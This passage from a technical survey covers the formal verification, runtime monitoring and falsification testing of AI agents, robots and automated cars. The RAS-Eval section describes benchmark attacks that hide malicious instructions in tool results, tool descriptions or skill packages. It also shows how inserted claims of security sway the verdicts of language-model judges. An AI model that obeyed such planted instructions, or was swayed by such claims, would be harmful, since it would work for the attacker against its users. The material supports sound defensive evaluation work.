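| Engine family | Best suited to | Memory between events | Main restriction |
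| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automata | A fixed list of predicates | Current state, plus any timers or counters | No variables for named objects |
| First-order monitors (MonPoly, DejaVu) | Payees, files and other named objects | Tables of relevant objects | Limits on future operators and negation |
| Stream monitors (TeSSLa, RTLola) | Sums, averages and data arriving at different rates | Recent values of each stream | The user writes equations instead of a short formula |
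| Signal-logic monitors (Breach) | Measured quantities | Recent readings and running minima | Results depend on units and sampling |

Automata need the least computation. ContrAgent, which uses progression to avoid building each automaton in full, took about 0.16 milliseconds per tool call on a laptop in one test. The time it takes per event depends on the formulas and predicates but not on the length of the trace.

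First-order monitors must store objects, so their memory use can grow with the number of payees or files. *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025) chose MonPoly over DejaVu because MonPoly handles both past and future operators, while DejaVu handles only past ones. MonPoly also accepts time limits, but it sometimes rejects a formula as not monitorable without making the reason clear. Negation is a common cause, because the approved payees fit in a finite table but the set of payees who are not approved is infinite.

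MonPoly can also be slow to report violations. According to *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017), it requires a time limit on every future operator except the outermost "always", and it reports a violation only after the whole time window has passed. Suppose a rule forbids deleting a file within 24 hours after a backup, and the agent deletes one after an hour. MonPoly reports the violation 23 hours after the deletion if the formula covers the 24 hours following each backup, but it can report it immediately if the formula covers the 24 hours preceding each deletion. With these restrictions, though, MonPoly was up to a thousand times faster than the paper's own prototype, which had not been optimised and could also handle events that arrive out of order.

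A stream monitor computes new sequences of values from the incoming ones, such as the average gap over the last minute, so it suits rules that need arithmetic. *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* (2020) traces the approach to the language Lola. RTLola extends Lola with sliding windows and with streams that arrive at different times, and TeSSLa handles signals that stay constant between events.

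RTLola can also calculate how much memory a monitor needs before it runs. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that RTLola finds the furthest back any equation refers to a stream and multiplies that by the size of one value. If an equation uses the gap from 100 readings ago and each reading takes 8 bytes, the monitor needs 800 bytes for those readings. Sliding windows take extra memory. Knowing the limit in advance is useful when the monitor runs on a small computer inside a robot.

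Signal-logic monitors calculate the robustness value, and on an unfinished run they can give a range for it. In the earlier example of five gap readings, the smallest margin was 0.5 m. Later readings cannot raise this minimum, so the final value is at most 0.5 m. It is at least −2 m, because a gap cannot be smaller than zero. A reading of 1.9 m would lower the upper limit to −0.1 m, and the run would then violate the rule regardless of later readings.

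A formally verified monitor such as VeriMon comes with a proof that its verdicts follow from the formula and the log, so it can serve as a reference for a faster monitor. If their verdicts on the same log differ, the faster monitor is the first place to look for a bug. The proof does not cover whether the formula expresses the intended requirement, or whether the log was produced by correct code, so errors such as the faulty keyword match for "slack" can remain.

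### A model checker used as a monitor

RAS-Eval, the system that Fu and colleagues built for tool-calling agents, checks runs with nuXmv, a program designed for model checking. It turns each recorded run into a model with a single path. Suppose an agent makes one call, to read a file, and gets one reply. The model then has four moments:

| Moment | What it represents | Predicates that are true |
| --- | --- | --- |
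| 0 | Before the run | none |
| 1 | The call | "calls read", "path is README.md" |
| 2 | The reply | "read returns", "reply contains hello" |
| 3 | After the run, repeated forever | none |

nuXmv can now check a formula such as F(calls_read ∧ path_is_README), though the verdict covers only this run. The last moment repeats because nuXmv's formulas describe infinite runs. Predicates about events are false there, while predicates about the computer keep their final values. This suits a run that the agent finished, but if a time limit cut the run short, every pending obligation counts as a violation.

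The benchmark has 200 ordinary tasks and 800 attacks. The attacks hide malicious instructions in a tool's results or description, or malicious code in a tool or a downloadable skill package. A security formula in RAS-Eval describes the attacker's goal, for example that a forbidden folder eventually exists, so the attack succeeded if the formula is satisfied. A language model wrote the 956 formulas for judging whether the ordinary tasks were completed, and people revised 128 of them after spot checks.

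Fu and colleagues compared RAS-Eval with two judges based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One judge read the materials in a prompt, and the other was an agent that could inspect the restored computer. The researchers took runs by the model Gemma-4-31B-it and changed only the text around the actions. They added a claim that the run was secure or a claim that it was insecure, condensed the record, or removed the model's reasoning.

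At least one of these changes altered the security verdict in 25.4% of runs for the prompt-based judge and 40.9% for the agent judge. RAS-Eval's verdicts never changed, as expected, because its formulas do not refer to the altered text. The comparison does not include repeat judgments of the unchanged records, so some of the judges' changed verdicts may be due to randomness.

There is some evidence of accuracy as well as stability. RAS-Eval's automatically written formulas agreed with AgentDojo's hand-written security checks in 95.2% of cases. Agreement on whether the agent had completed its task was lower, at 84.5%, partly because some formulas required the task to be done in one particular way.

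One check takes about 0.3 seconds, which is fast enough for grading finished runs. The prompt-based judge takes 37 to 59 seconds, and the agent judge takes 91 to 104. Rechecking after every event would take roughly 7 to 11 seconds per run, so an incremental monitor like ContrAgent is a better choice for live use.

A low attack success rate does not prove that an agent is secure. With the agent software Hermes, Mistral-Small-3.2 had an attack success rate of 11.2% but completed just 12.2% of its tasks. GLM-5.2 had an attack success rate of 37.6% and completed 81.7% of its tasks. Fu and colleagues therefore also report how much of the task an agent completes without any attack succeeding. By that measure, GLM-5.2 scores 50.0% and Mistral-Small-3.2 scores 4.2%.

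### Judging understanding, plans and actions separately

A household robot can break a rule because it misunderstood the rule, made an unsafe plan or carried out a safe plan badly. *SENTINEL* tests these three stages separately. First, a model translates safety rules from English into LTL, and a program tests whether each formula is equivalent to a reference formula. Next, the model writes five plans for each of 91 tasks in the simulator VirtualHome, and a checker compares the plans with the LTL rules. Finally, the agent performs each of 211 tasks five times in another simulator, AI2-THOR.

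| Model | Rules translated correctly | Safe plans | Safe runs | Safe and successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 translated the most rules correctly and wrote the safest plans, yet only about a third of its runs were safe. The researchers attributed much of the drop to details that a plan leaves out, such as the exact coordinates where the robot places a phone near water. The low-level controllers that move the robot also lack safety checks. However, the last stage used a different simulator and more tasks, so the drop does not measure the effect of execution alone.

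The researchers also tested whether the checker's findings help an agent improve. Claude Opus 4.7 got up to three rounds of feedback from either the formal checker or another copy of the model acting as judge. The share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points with the checker and by 5.2 with the judge. The judge had overlooked or misidentified the problem in nearly 83% of unsafe runs. The checker had an advantage because its feedback came from the same kind of formulas that the evaluation used to define safety.

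*SENTINEL* merges several runs into a tree to judge them together. Runs share a branch until they diverge, so the checker examines their common beginning only once. For a rule such as A G ¬unsafe, checking the tree gives the same result as checking each run separately, but is faster. The checker can also use the tree to test properties that no single run can show, such as whether some branch from a given point leads back to safety.

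Five runs are still a small sample. If a robot breaks a rule in one run out of ten, and the runs are independent, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will contain a violation.

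## Describing test situations and searching them for violations

A safety rule states what the agent must not do, but not the situation in which to test it. The gap rule, for example, applies both in a car park and on a motorway. To run a test, somebody must also write a scenario, which describes where the truck is, how fast it drives and when it brakes. Writing rules and scenarios separately lets a tester check the same rule in many situations and check several rules in the same situation. The results cover only the situations that the scenario allows, so a car without working brakes could pass if the truck never brakes in any of them.

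### Scenic: a program that generates tests

A scenario with fixed values gives a single test, while purely random values give mostly nonsense. Fremont and colleagues point out that a dozen cars placed at random would often face sideways or overlap. In Scenic, the tester instead writes a program that defines a probability distribution over scenes and over the behaviour of everything that moves in them. Each sample from the distribution is one concrete test. Here is an invented car-following scenario, slightly simplified:

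```
start_gap = Range(20, 40)   # metres
speed = Range(10, 25)       # metres per second

ego = Car with behavior AgentUnderTest(speed)
Truck ahead of ego by start_gap,
    with behavior DriveThenBrake(speed)
```

The name "ego" marks the car under test, and "Range" picks a value uniformly at random. The tester defines the two behaviours elsewhere in the program. Any details the tester leaves out take default values, so the car starts at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic.

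A scenario can be as general as "a car on the road" or as specific as a car at exact coordinates. Fremont and colleagues recommend moving between general and specific scenarios when debugging. A tester can start from one known failure, vary some features of the scene while holding the others constant, and see which features affect the failure.

Each simulator needs the object library and interface layer described earlier. If agents move, the interface layer must also pass their actions to the simulator, as Scenic's *Interfacing to New Simulators* explains. Scenic's *Supported Simulators* describes a shared driving vocabulary that lets one program run in both CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, and a simple physics simulator included with Scenic. The tests may still differ, because "brake hard" can mean a different deceleration in each simulator.

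### OpenSCENARIO: the industry standard

OpenSCENARIO, the car industry's standard for describing scenarios, has two forms. ASAM (2026), which publishes both, intends the XML form for precise, predictable scenarios and the DSL (domain-specific language) form for large-scale testing.

In the XML form, whose version 1.4.0 appeared on 8 May 2026, the author writes a storyboard. When a condition becomes true, for example when the gap falls below 15 m, it triggers an event, and the event starts an action such as braking. In the DSL, whose version 2.2.0 appeared on 19 March 2026, the author can state constraints and leave a tool to choose values that satisfy them. This allows three levels of abstraction:

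- abstract: a truck brakes in front of the car
- logical: the truck starts 20 to 40 m ahead
- concrete: the truck starts 23 m ahead.

The DSL also supports coverage metrics, which measure how much of the intended range of situations the tests have reached. For example, a thousand runs that all start with a gap of 35 to 40 m would leave most of the range above untested, which the number of runs alone would not show.

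Unlike Scenic, the DSL has no built-in probability distributions for parameters. ASAM (2026) leaves them to external code, so two tools could generate very different mixtures of tests from the same constraints. This matters much more for estimating how often violations occur than for finding a single violation.

The XML standard does not cover test verdicts, detailed vehicle dynamics or most driver behaviour. A file can set the weather, but ASAM does not specify how a simulator should interpret it, so rain could make the road slippery in one simulator and only change the picture in another. The lack of verdicts matters little because a monitor can supply them. The DSL includes checks, but a rule written there works only with tools that read the DSL, so a rule meant for many simulators is better kept in the monitor.

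Tools lag well behind the standard. In *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA*, Gamage and Gamage (2026) report that existing CARLA tools supported the DSL only partly, and that older parsers produced syntax errors on the standard's own library files. Their compiler handles version 2.1, from March 2024, and they leave 2.2.0 to future work. They also say that pedestrians' intentions, right of way at intersections and random weather need more work. The XML form has much wider support, although they estimate that it takes 150 to 300 lines where the DSL takes 20 to 50.

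In the demonstration, a lorry overtakes a car, cuts in and brakes. The script also controls the car, including its evasive lane change, so the demonstration tests the compiler rather than a driving agent. The published script defines one speed as 35 km/h multiplied by 10 km/h, which may be a misprint, since the product of two speeds is not a speed. A tool that converts to metres per second first would get 27 m/s (97 km/h), while one that multiplies the numbers as written would get 350 km/h.

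### Falsification step by step

Sampling a scenario at random wastes information, because some tests come much closer to a violation than others. Falsification uses the robustness value to decide what to try next:

1. Choose values for the scenario.
2. Simulate it.
3. Compute the robustness value of the trace.
4. If the value is negative, stop and report a violation.
5. Otherwise, choose new values that seem likely to give a lower robustness value, and return to step 2.

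The search tries to minimise ρ(φ, M(x)), where x stands for the scenario's values, M(x) for the trace the simulator produces, and φ for the rule.

If the car and truck in the Scenic program above brake equally hard, but the car starts braking one second late, it keeps its full speed during that second. The smallest gap is then the starting gap minus the distance the car covers in that second. The search uses only the robustness value, not this formula.

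| Iteration | Starting gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Smallest gap (m) | Robustness of the gap rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| 2 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 23 | 22 | 1 | −1 |

In the second iteration, the search tries a higher speed. The robustness value falls, so the search keeps that speed and shortens the starting gap, which produces a violation. Random sampling would find a violation in about 8% of runs here, or after 12 runs on average, so the search saves only a little time.

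The savings are larger when a violation requires several values to be right at once. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a standard model of a car with automatic transmission, whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search sets the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three. Full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds and a robustness value of +0.42. Full throttle throughout gives a top speed of 120.2, which breaks the limit, and a robustness value of −0.21.

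A search has no guidance where the robustness value is flat. In the same model, rules about gear changes depend on a whole number, the selected gear, so small changes to the throttle often leave the robustness value unchanged. Rules for tool-calling agents have the same problem. "No refund before a policy check" contains only true-or-false predicates, so a run in which the agent nearly skipped the check gets the same score as one in which it never came close to skipping it.

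### VerifAI and several rules at once

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit that connects these parts. A tester describes the environment in Scenic. VerifAI then samples values, sends them to a simulator and scores the returned trace with a temporal-logic monitor. Some of its samplers ignore the scores, while others use them, for example to sample more often from the parts of each range that have produced violations.

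In one experiment, a car had to change lanes around traffic cones and a broken-down car. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the lane change was meant to begin 15 m from them. VerifAI varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the car under test. It found a crash in which the broken-down car was orange. The network had failed to detect the cones in front of that car, so the lane change began too late. The rule about keeping a distance from the cones exposed the error, so the test needed no separate rule about recognising them.

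VerifAI stores violations in a table with one row per violation and one column per feature of the scene. If "orange" appears in most rows, the tester has a first clue to the cause.

A car has to obey several rules, and some violations matter more than others. In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) added rulebooks, the partial rankings introduced earlier, to VerifAI. The search compares two tests by their robustness values on each rule. Test B is worse than test A if B has a lower value on at least one rule and, for every rule where A has the lower value, B has a lower value on a more important rule. In their example, test A has a value of 1 on all six rules. Test B has a value of 2 on rule 3 and 0 on rule 5, and otherwise matches A. Rule 5 outranks rule 3, so B is worse. When the ranking does not determine which test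 is worse, the search keeps both.

They also changed how the search picks values, to stop it from returning to the same kind of violation. The new sampler divides each range into intervals and picks the interval with the highest value of

share of tests with violations + √(2 ln t / T)

where t is the number of tests so far and T is the number in that interval. After 100 tests, an interval with violations in 20 of its 50 tests scores 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83. An interval with no violations in four tests scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the sampler tries that one next.

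In the main experiment, five other vehicles approached an intersection, and the car had to stay at least 5 m from each, measured between centres. With the five rules ranked, the search found a scenario that violated four of them at once, or all five when it ran simulations in parallel. Without a ranking, it found scenarios that violated three, or four in parallel. When the researchers merged the rules into one that failed only if all five did, the search found no violations. The merged rule's robustness value is the largest of the five, so progress towards violating the other four does not change it. The merged search also used a different sampler, so merging may not explain the whole difference. Some of the violations may be harmless, since cars side by side in neighbouring lanes 3.5 m wide would break the 5 m rule.

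### The 2026 competition

The yearly competition ARCH-COMP compares falsification tools on shared models. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) report the 2026 results in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*. Eight tools took part. Most searches involve random choices, so each tool had ten trials per rule, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The organisers added uniform random sampling as a baseline.

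The table shows results for four rules for the automatic-transmission model under the stricter of two input formats. Each cell gives the number of trials that found a violation, followed by the mean number of simulations in those trials.

| Rule | Random sampling | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (30.7) | 8 (472.6) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,131.7) |
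| Engine speed below 4,750 for 10 s | 10 (18.8) | 10 (20.7) | 7 (52.4) | 10 (1) | 10 (13.7) |
| After a shift into fourth gear, stay there for 2.5 s | 10 (47.9) | 10 (23.3) | 10 (40.4) | 10 (161) | 10 (37.4) |
| If engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (472.2) | 10 (53.3) | 10 (252.4) | 9 (316.7) | 6 (782.2) |

CRLFal trains a neural network by trial and error to choose inputs. ForeSee searches over the parts of the formula to avoid comparing quantities with different units. GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5 to generate inputs. Ψ-TaLiRo fits a statistical model to the results so far.

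Khandait and colleagues name no winner, and the table supports that choice. Random sampling never broke the first rule in up to 15,000 simulations, while GLLMPro broke it on the first attempt every time. On the gear rule, GLLMPro needed over three times as many simulations as random sampling. CRLFal did well on all four rules with a limit of only 100 simulations per trial. Ψ-TaLiRo had a harder task than the others because it shared its 1,500 simulations among all the rules for a model. The comparison also lacks FReaK, which did not compete in 2026 but had the best result in 2025 on 20 of the 21 rules that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues examined.

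An experiment by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggests why a language model can succeed on the first attempt. When GPT-5-nano, a small model from 2025, received only numbered inputs and robustness values, it needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed rule and failed in one of ten trials. When the prompt also contained the rule and names such as "throttle" and "brake", it needed an average of 1.4. The model may have applied general knowledge that full throttle makes a car go fast, though this old public benchmark may also have been in its training data. With the full prompt and the larger GPT-5-mini, their tool beat the best 2025 competitor on 12 of the 21 rules and tied on two. But GPT-5-mini took about 82 seconds per iteration on the car model, so the method makes most sense when each simulation is slow or expensive.

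The organisers also checked the submitted violations independently, and some failed the check. The tool FalCAuN evaluates a rule only at intervals, which causes the sampling errors described earlier. In another case, the checker rejected valid inputs because a throttle angle just below the limit of 61.2° had become exactly 61.2° in the exported file.

### When one bad run is luck

So far we have assumed that repeated runs of a scenario give the same trace, and therefore a single robustness value. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, reran identical tests in CARLA and another simulator, BeamNG. From the same starting scene, the car passed a cyclist safely in one run and hit the cyclist in another. The verdict changed between runs for between 1% and 74% of tests, depending on the test setup and the rule.

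A search makes this worse because it selects for bad results, including those caused by chance. In the earlier example, with a starting gap of 25 m and a speed of 22 m/s, the smallest gap is normally 3 m. If the simulator delivers one sensor message a tenth of a second late, the car covers another 2.2 m before braking, and the smallest gap is 0.8 m. If such a delay happens in 2% of runs, and a search tries 100 scenarios that fail only when it happens, the chance of at least one violation is 87%. The search then reports the scenario that failed as the dangerous one, though it is no worse than the other 99.

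Rerunning each candidate test helps find violations. Amini and colleagues compared a random search that ran every test once with one that ran each test several times and kept the worst result. The search with repeated runs found between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the setup. Some improvement was inevitable, since the worst of several runs can't be better than the first. Keeping the worst result suits a tester who wants to know whether a violation can happen in that simulator. The average is a better guide for deciding where to search next, because one unlucky run affects it less.

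If each candidate is run five times, a budget of 1,500 simulations covers only 300 scenarios. It takes fewer simulations to run most candidates once, rerun the most promising ones, and repeat any reported violation perhaps twenty times. The report should then give the count, such as "violated in 3 of 20 runs", instead of just "violated", because the developer will probably look for the cause in a different place if only one run in 20 breaks the rule than if all 20 do.

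The same caution applies when a tester simplifies a failing scenario by removing vehicles one at a time. If the failure disappears, the removed vehicle may have caused it, or the next run may have passed by chance. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) therefore uses a statistical criterion to decide whether a simplified test still fails. Rerunning a test in one simulator cannot reveal a fault that the simulator produces every time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns about searches that score tests in a single simulator, and a later section covers searches that use several simulators.

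Randomness in the agent requires the same reruns as randomness in the simulator, but the failures it causes can also occur in real use. If a household robot forgets the stove in two of 20 identical runs because its language model samples different words, users can expect the same behaviour at home.

### Interpreting a violation or a failed search

A violation found by the search shows that the agent can break the rule in that simulator, in a situation the scenario allows. It does not show how often the agent does so. In the worked example, the agent broke the rule in one of three tests, though it breaks it in only 8% of the scenario's situations. For this reason, Viswanadha and colleagues calculated confidence intervals only for a sampler that ignores earlier results. Even the 8% depends on the uniform ranges chosen for the scenario, and real traffic may rarely combine short gaps with high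 speeds.

A search that finds no violation is weak evidence that a system is safe. One competition rule requires the pressure in a steam condenser to stay between 87 and 87.5 for five seconds. None of the tools that tried it in 2026 found a violation, but Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list a 2025 result in which FReaK found one in all ten trials, after 45 simulations on average.

Part-X, a method within Ψ-TaLiRo, searches for violations and estimates what fraction of the possible inputs violate the rule, but its bounds also need careful reading. For a rule about second gear, Part-X found violations in all ten trials, yet its upper bound on the fraction, at 95% confidence, was zero to the precision given. Random sampling needed 74 simulations on average to find a violation of the same rule, which suggests a fraction of more than 1%, unless the two methods searched different sets of inputs.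 Khandait and colleagues publish these bounds without analysing them in depth.

One easy way to check a search that found no violations is to plant a fault. A tester can make the car brake half a second late, enough to cause violations somewhere in the scenario, and rerun the same search with the same budget. If the search misses the planted fault, its earlier failure to find a real one is only weak evidence that none exists.

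## Proving a rule from a model of the agent and its environment

However many tests a search runs, an untested case might still violate the rule. A proof can show that no case does, but only for a model of the agent and its environment, and only if the proof method covers every behaviour the model allows.

### Model checking as a search for a bad state

A model checker can prove a safety rule by listing every state the model can reach. For example, a small model of the stove rule advances one minute at a time. A state records whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. If the stove is on and the robot is out, the state also records how many minutes this has lasted, from 0 to 10. The model has 14 states, and the one with a count of 10 is the bad state.

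Suppose the robot always turns the stove off before it leaves, and nobody else can turn it on. The search begins with the robot in the kitchen and the stove on. Each round adds the states that can come next:

| Round | New states |
| --- | --- |
| Start | stove on, robot in kitchen |
| 1 | stove off, robot in kitchen |
| 2 | stove off, robot out |
| 3 | none |

Round 3 finds no new states, so the search has visited every reachable state, and the bad state is not among them. The rule therefore holds on every run of the model, however long.

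If the user can also turn the stove on by phone, the search goes from "stove off, robot out" to "stove on, robot out, 0 minutes" and follows the count up to 10. The path to the bad state is a counterexample that shows a developer how the rule fails. One repair is to make the robot come back before the count reaches six. The search then ends after nine states, and the rule holds again in the model. It could still fail if somebody shuts the kitchen door, because the model doesn't include the door.

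This kind of model checking treats every choice by the robot, the user or the simulator as possible and assigns no probabilities, so a one-in-a-million event counts as much as a daily one. Its main limit is the number of states, which can double with each extra true-or-false fact. Thirty more facts can multiply the number of states by over a billion.

### Checking an agent's decision program

A hand-written model of an agent may differ from the agent's actual program. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) avoids this problem by exploring the program itself. It works on agents written in languages such as Gwendolen, whose programs explicitly define the agent's beliefs, its goals and the plan it follows in each situation. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) point out in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that AJPF checks the code the agent will run, and does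 so in advance, so the check doesn't slow the agent down.

Verification still requires a model of the environment. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) checked a cruise-control agent that receives four facts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. The simplest model allows any combination of these facts at any moment, so AJPF tries all 16 combinations each time the agent consults its sensors. AJPF proved that, once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it always eventually believes so again or brakes. The proof covered 7,378 states and took about 12 minutes.

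The researchers then added two assumptions: the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. The proof now took 2,947 states and four and a half minutes, but it no longer applied to a driver who accelerates when it is unsafe.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, used AJPF for a robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a separate Gwendolen agent stops it if an obstacle comes within 5 cm. The agent has a single plan, which is to stop when it believes it is too close. AJPF verified

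G(too_close → F stopped)

The original requirement was to stop "immediately". AJPF cannot handle deadlines, so the formula uses "eventually", and a robot that stops a minute after hitting a wall would satisfy it. The formula's two predicates, "too close" and "stopped", represent the agent's beliefs rather than the robot's actual state. In the paper's code excerpt, the test environment sometimes makes "stopped" true but never "too close". Unless the full code differs, the proof is vacuous because the agent never believes it is too close.

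A second proof covers the program that passes driving commands to the wheels. Benjumea and colleagues modelled its logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it replaces every command with zero speed after a stop request. The two proofs leave out the laser sensor, the path planner and all probabilities. In laboratory tests with moved and moving obstacles, the robot stopped every time. But the researchers note that stopping is not always safe, for example next to a hazard.

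### Computing a probability by hand

Proving that a violation is unlikely requires a model with probabilities. The simplest such model is a discrete-time Markov chain. It consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, and a probability P(s, s′) of moving from each state s to each state s′ in one step. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1, and they depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there.

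Here is an invented chain for one dinner:

| From | To kitchen | To out | To served | To unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen, stove on | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Out, stove on | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Dinner served, stove off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let k be the probability of ever reaching "unsafe" from the kitchen, and o the same probability from outside. Each equals the average over the possible next states:

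k = 0.25 o

o = 0.2 + 0.8 k

Substituting the second equation into the first gives k = 0.05 + 0.2k, so k = 0.0625. We can check this by adding up the probabilities of the routes. The robot leaves once and stays out too long with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Each extra trip out and back multiplies this by 0.2, so the total is 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.002 + … = 0.0625. The robot gets through dinner safely with probability 0.9375, so the rule P≥0.99 [G ¬unsafe] fails.

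The 0.25 depends on both the robot's decisions and the user's requests. If nobody knows how often the user calls, a Markov decision process can leave the user's choices unspecified, and a model checker can compute the worst case. Here the worst user calls the robot away every time, so k = o. This gives k = 1, because the robot never finishes dinner and eventually stays out too long. The answer is therefore 100% for the worst user, compared with 6% for an average one.

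The chain also ignores how long the robot has been out. The robot's chance of coming back is 0.8 whether it left one minute ago or nine. A more accurate model would have a separate state for each minute, as in the model-checking example.

### Chains for language models

A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution. Its output is a Markov chain if each state is the whole text so far, but with thousands of possible tokens at every step, the chain is far too large to check. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, build a smaller chain. At each step they add tokens, starting with the most likely, until the combined probability reaches a threshold or the number of tokens reaches a limit. The remaining tokens all lead to a single end state. For Google's model Gemma, the three most likely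 tokens reach a combined probability of 90% on average.

The user also supplies a function that turns a text into a number, such as a count of male and female terms. The model checker Storm then computes the probability of reaching a text with a given count.

This result is exact for the reduced chain, but the end states can hold most of the probability. If every step keeps 90% of the probability, ten steps keep 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the end states hold the other 65%. The true probability of biased text could then be anywhere from 0 to 65%, even if the computed probability is zero. The result also covers only one prompt and a fixed length of text, with no tools or users responding along the way.

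For agents that take many steps, researchers instead estimate a much coarser chain from recorded runs, as ProbGuard does. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds tests of whether such a chain fits the recorded runs. Its tool, TraceToChain, groups similar steps into states such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry", and counts the moves between them. Each completed run ends in success or failure.

The tool calculates the probability of an ending by multiplying the expected number of visits to each state by the chance of moving directly from there to that ending, then adding up the results. If the matrix Q contains the probabilities of moving between non-final states, the expected visits are the entries of (I − Q)⁻¹. In the stove chain, the robot is out 0.3125 times per dinner on average, which again gives 0.3125 × 0.2 = 0.0625.

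TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two tests:

- A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the number of steps that successful runs take in the recordings with the number the chain predicts.
- The Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, checks whether a chain that also remembers the previous state would describe the data better.

On 15 sets of artificial traces whose next step depended on the last two states, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none and the Akaike criterion rejected all. The two tests together accepted all 30 sets that came from a true Markov chain. The researchers also fitted chains to half of the simulated traces for seven agent designs. When compared with the other half, the predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. The researchers have not yet tested the method on raw traces from benchmarks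 such as τ-bench, so how well Markov chains fit real agents remains unknown.

The tests are less useful for a safety rule. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only successful runs, so it can miss errors in how the chain describes failures. TraceToChain also adds one to every count so no move gets a probability of zero. In a chain with six non-final states, a state with 100 recorded visits and no failures still gets an estimated 1 in 108 chance of failing next. For a violation that happens once in a million runs, that estimate would mostly reflect the added count.

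### One model for several tools

Model checkers often have their own input languages, so using two checkers can mean writing the model twice. JANI, a format from 2017, describes a system as a set of Markov decision processes that run in parallel, with shared variables and a list of steps that must happen together. Any tool that reads JANI can check the same model.

*AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) connects JANI to the Robot Operating System (ROS 2), which is widely used to link a robot's programs. The tool reads the robot's behaviour tree, a diagram of which action to try next, in its original file format. Developers describe the other programs and the environment as state machines, and the tool translates all of this into JANI. For every message between programs, it adds a small process that records whether the message is still waiting.

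In their example, a robot arm moves a block, and the block falls from the gripper half the time. The rule was that the arm either finishes the move or starts a recovery in time. The checker reported a 0.499 probability of meeting this rule. The recorded runs showed that the rule failed because the behaviour tree checked whether the block had fallen only before the move began. After the researchers replaced one node so that the tree kept checking, the probability rose to 1.

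The checker sampled runs of the model, with 95% confidence and a maximum error of 0.01, so the result is not strictly a proof, and a rare failure could remain. Sampling made the method practical. In a test with a robot moving around a grid, the checker's running time grew linearly with the size of the grid, while BehaVerify, which checks every state, had a running time that grew exponentially. BehaVerify was faster on small grids. If the model is small enough, a tool that reads JANI and checks every state could in principle use the same file.

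The state machines may also differ from the robot's real programs. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) narrows this gap. A model checker proves properties of a formal model, and the robot then runs that same model, connected to its real sensors and actions.

### ScenicProver: combining proofs with tests

A car's control code may be simple enough to prove correct even if its camera software is not. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines proofs of some parts with tests of others. A developer divides the system into components and lists what each one senses, what it does, and what it receives from and sends to other components. A component can be readable code or a black box. Each has an assume-guarantee contract written in temporal logic, and a Scenic program describes the environment.

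Their first example is an automatic emergency brake that must keep the car more than 5 m from the car ahead. It relies on three contracts:

- Perception: the estimated distance is within 0.1 m of the true one.
- Control: if the estimate falls below a danger threshold, the car brakes fully.
- Brakes: full braking slows the car by a fixed amount per time step.

The control contract has a proof in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. But the researchers assume that the brake contract holds with a probability of at least 99%, which a manufacturer might establish by separate tests. Another Lean proof shows that the contracts together imply the 5 m rule.

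Perception uses the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are within 0.1 m of the true distance, so the median is too, whatever the camera reading is. For example, if the true distance is 20 m and the readings are 20.05, 19.94 and 35, the median is 20.05. This argument covers 35% of the test situations without simulation, and the tool runs all its simulations on the other 65%.

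To combine two contracts that must both hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, ScenicProver uses

p₁ + p₂ − 1

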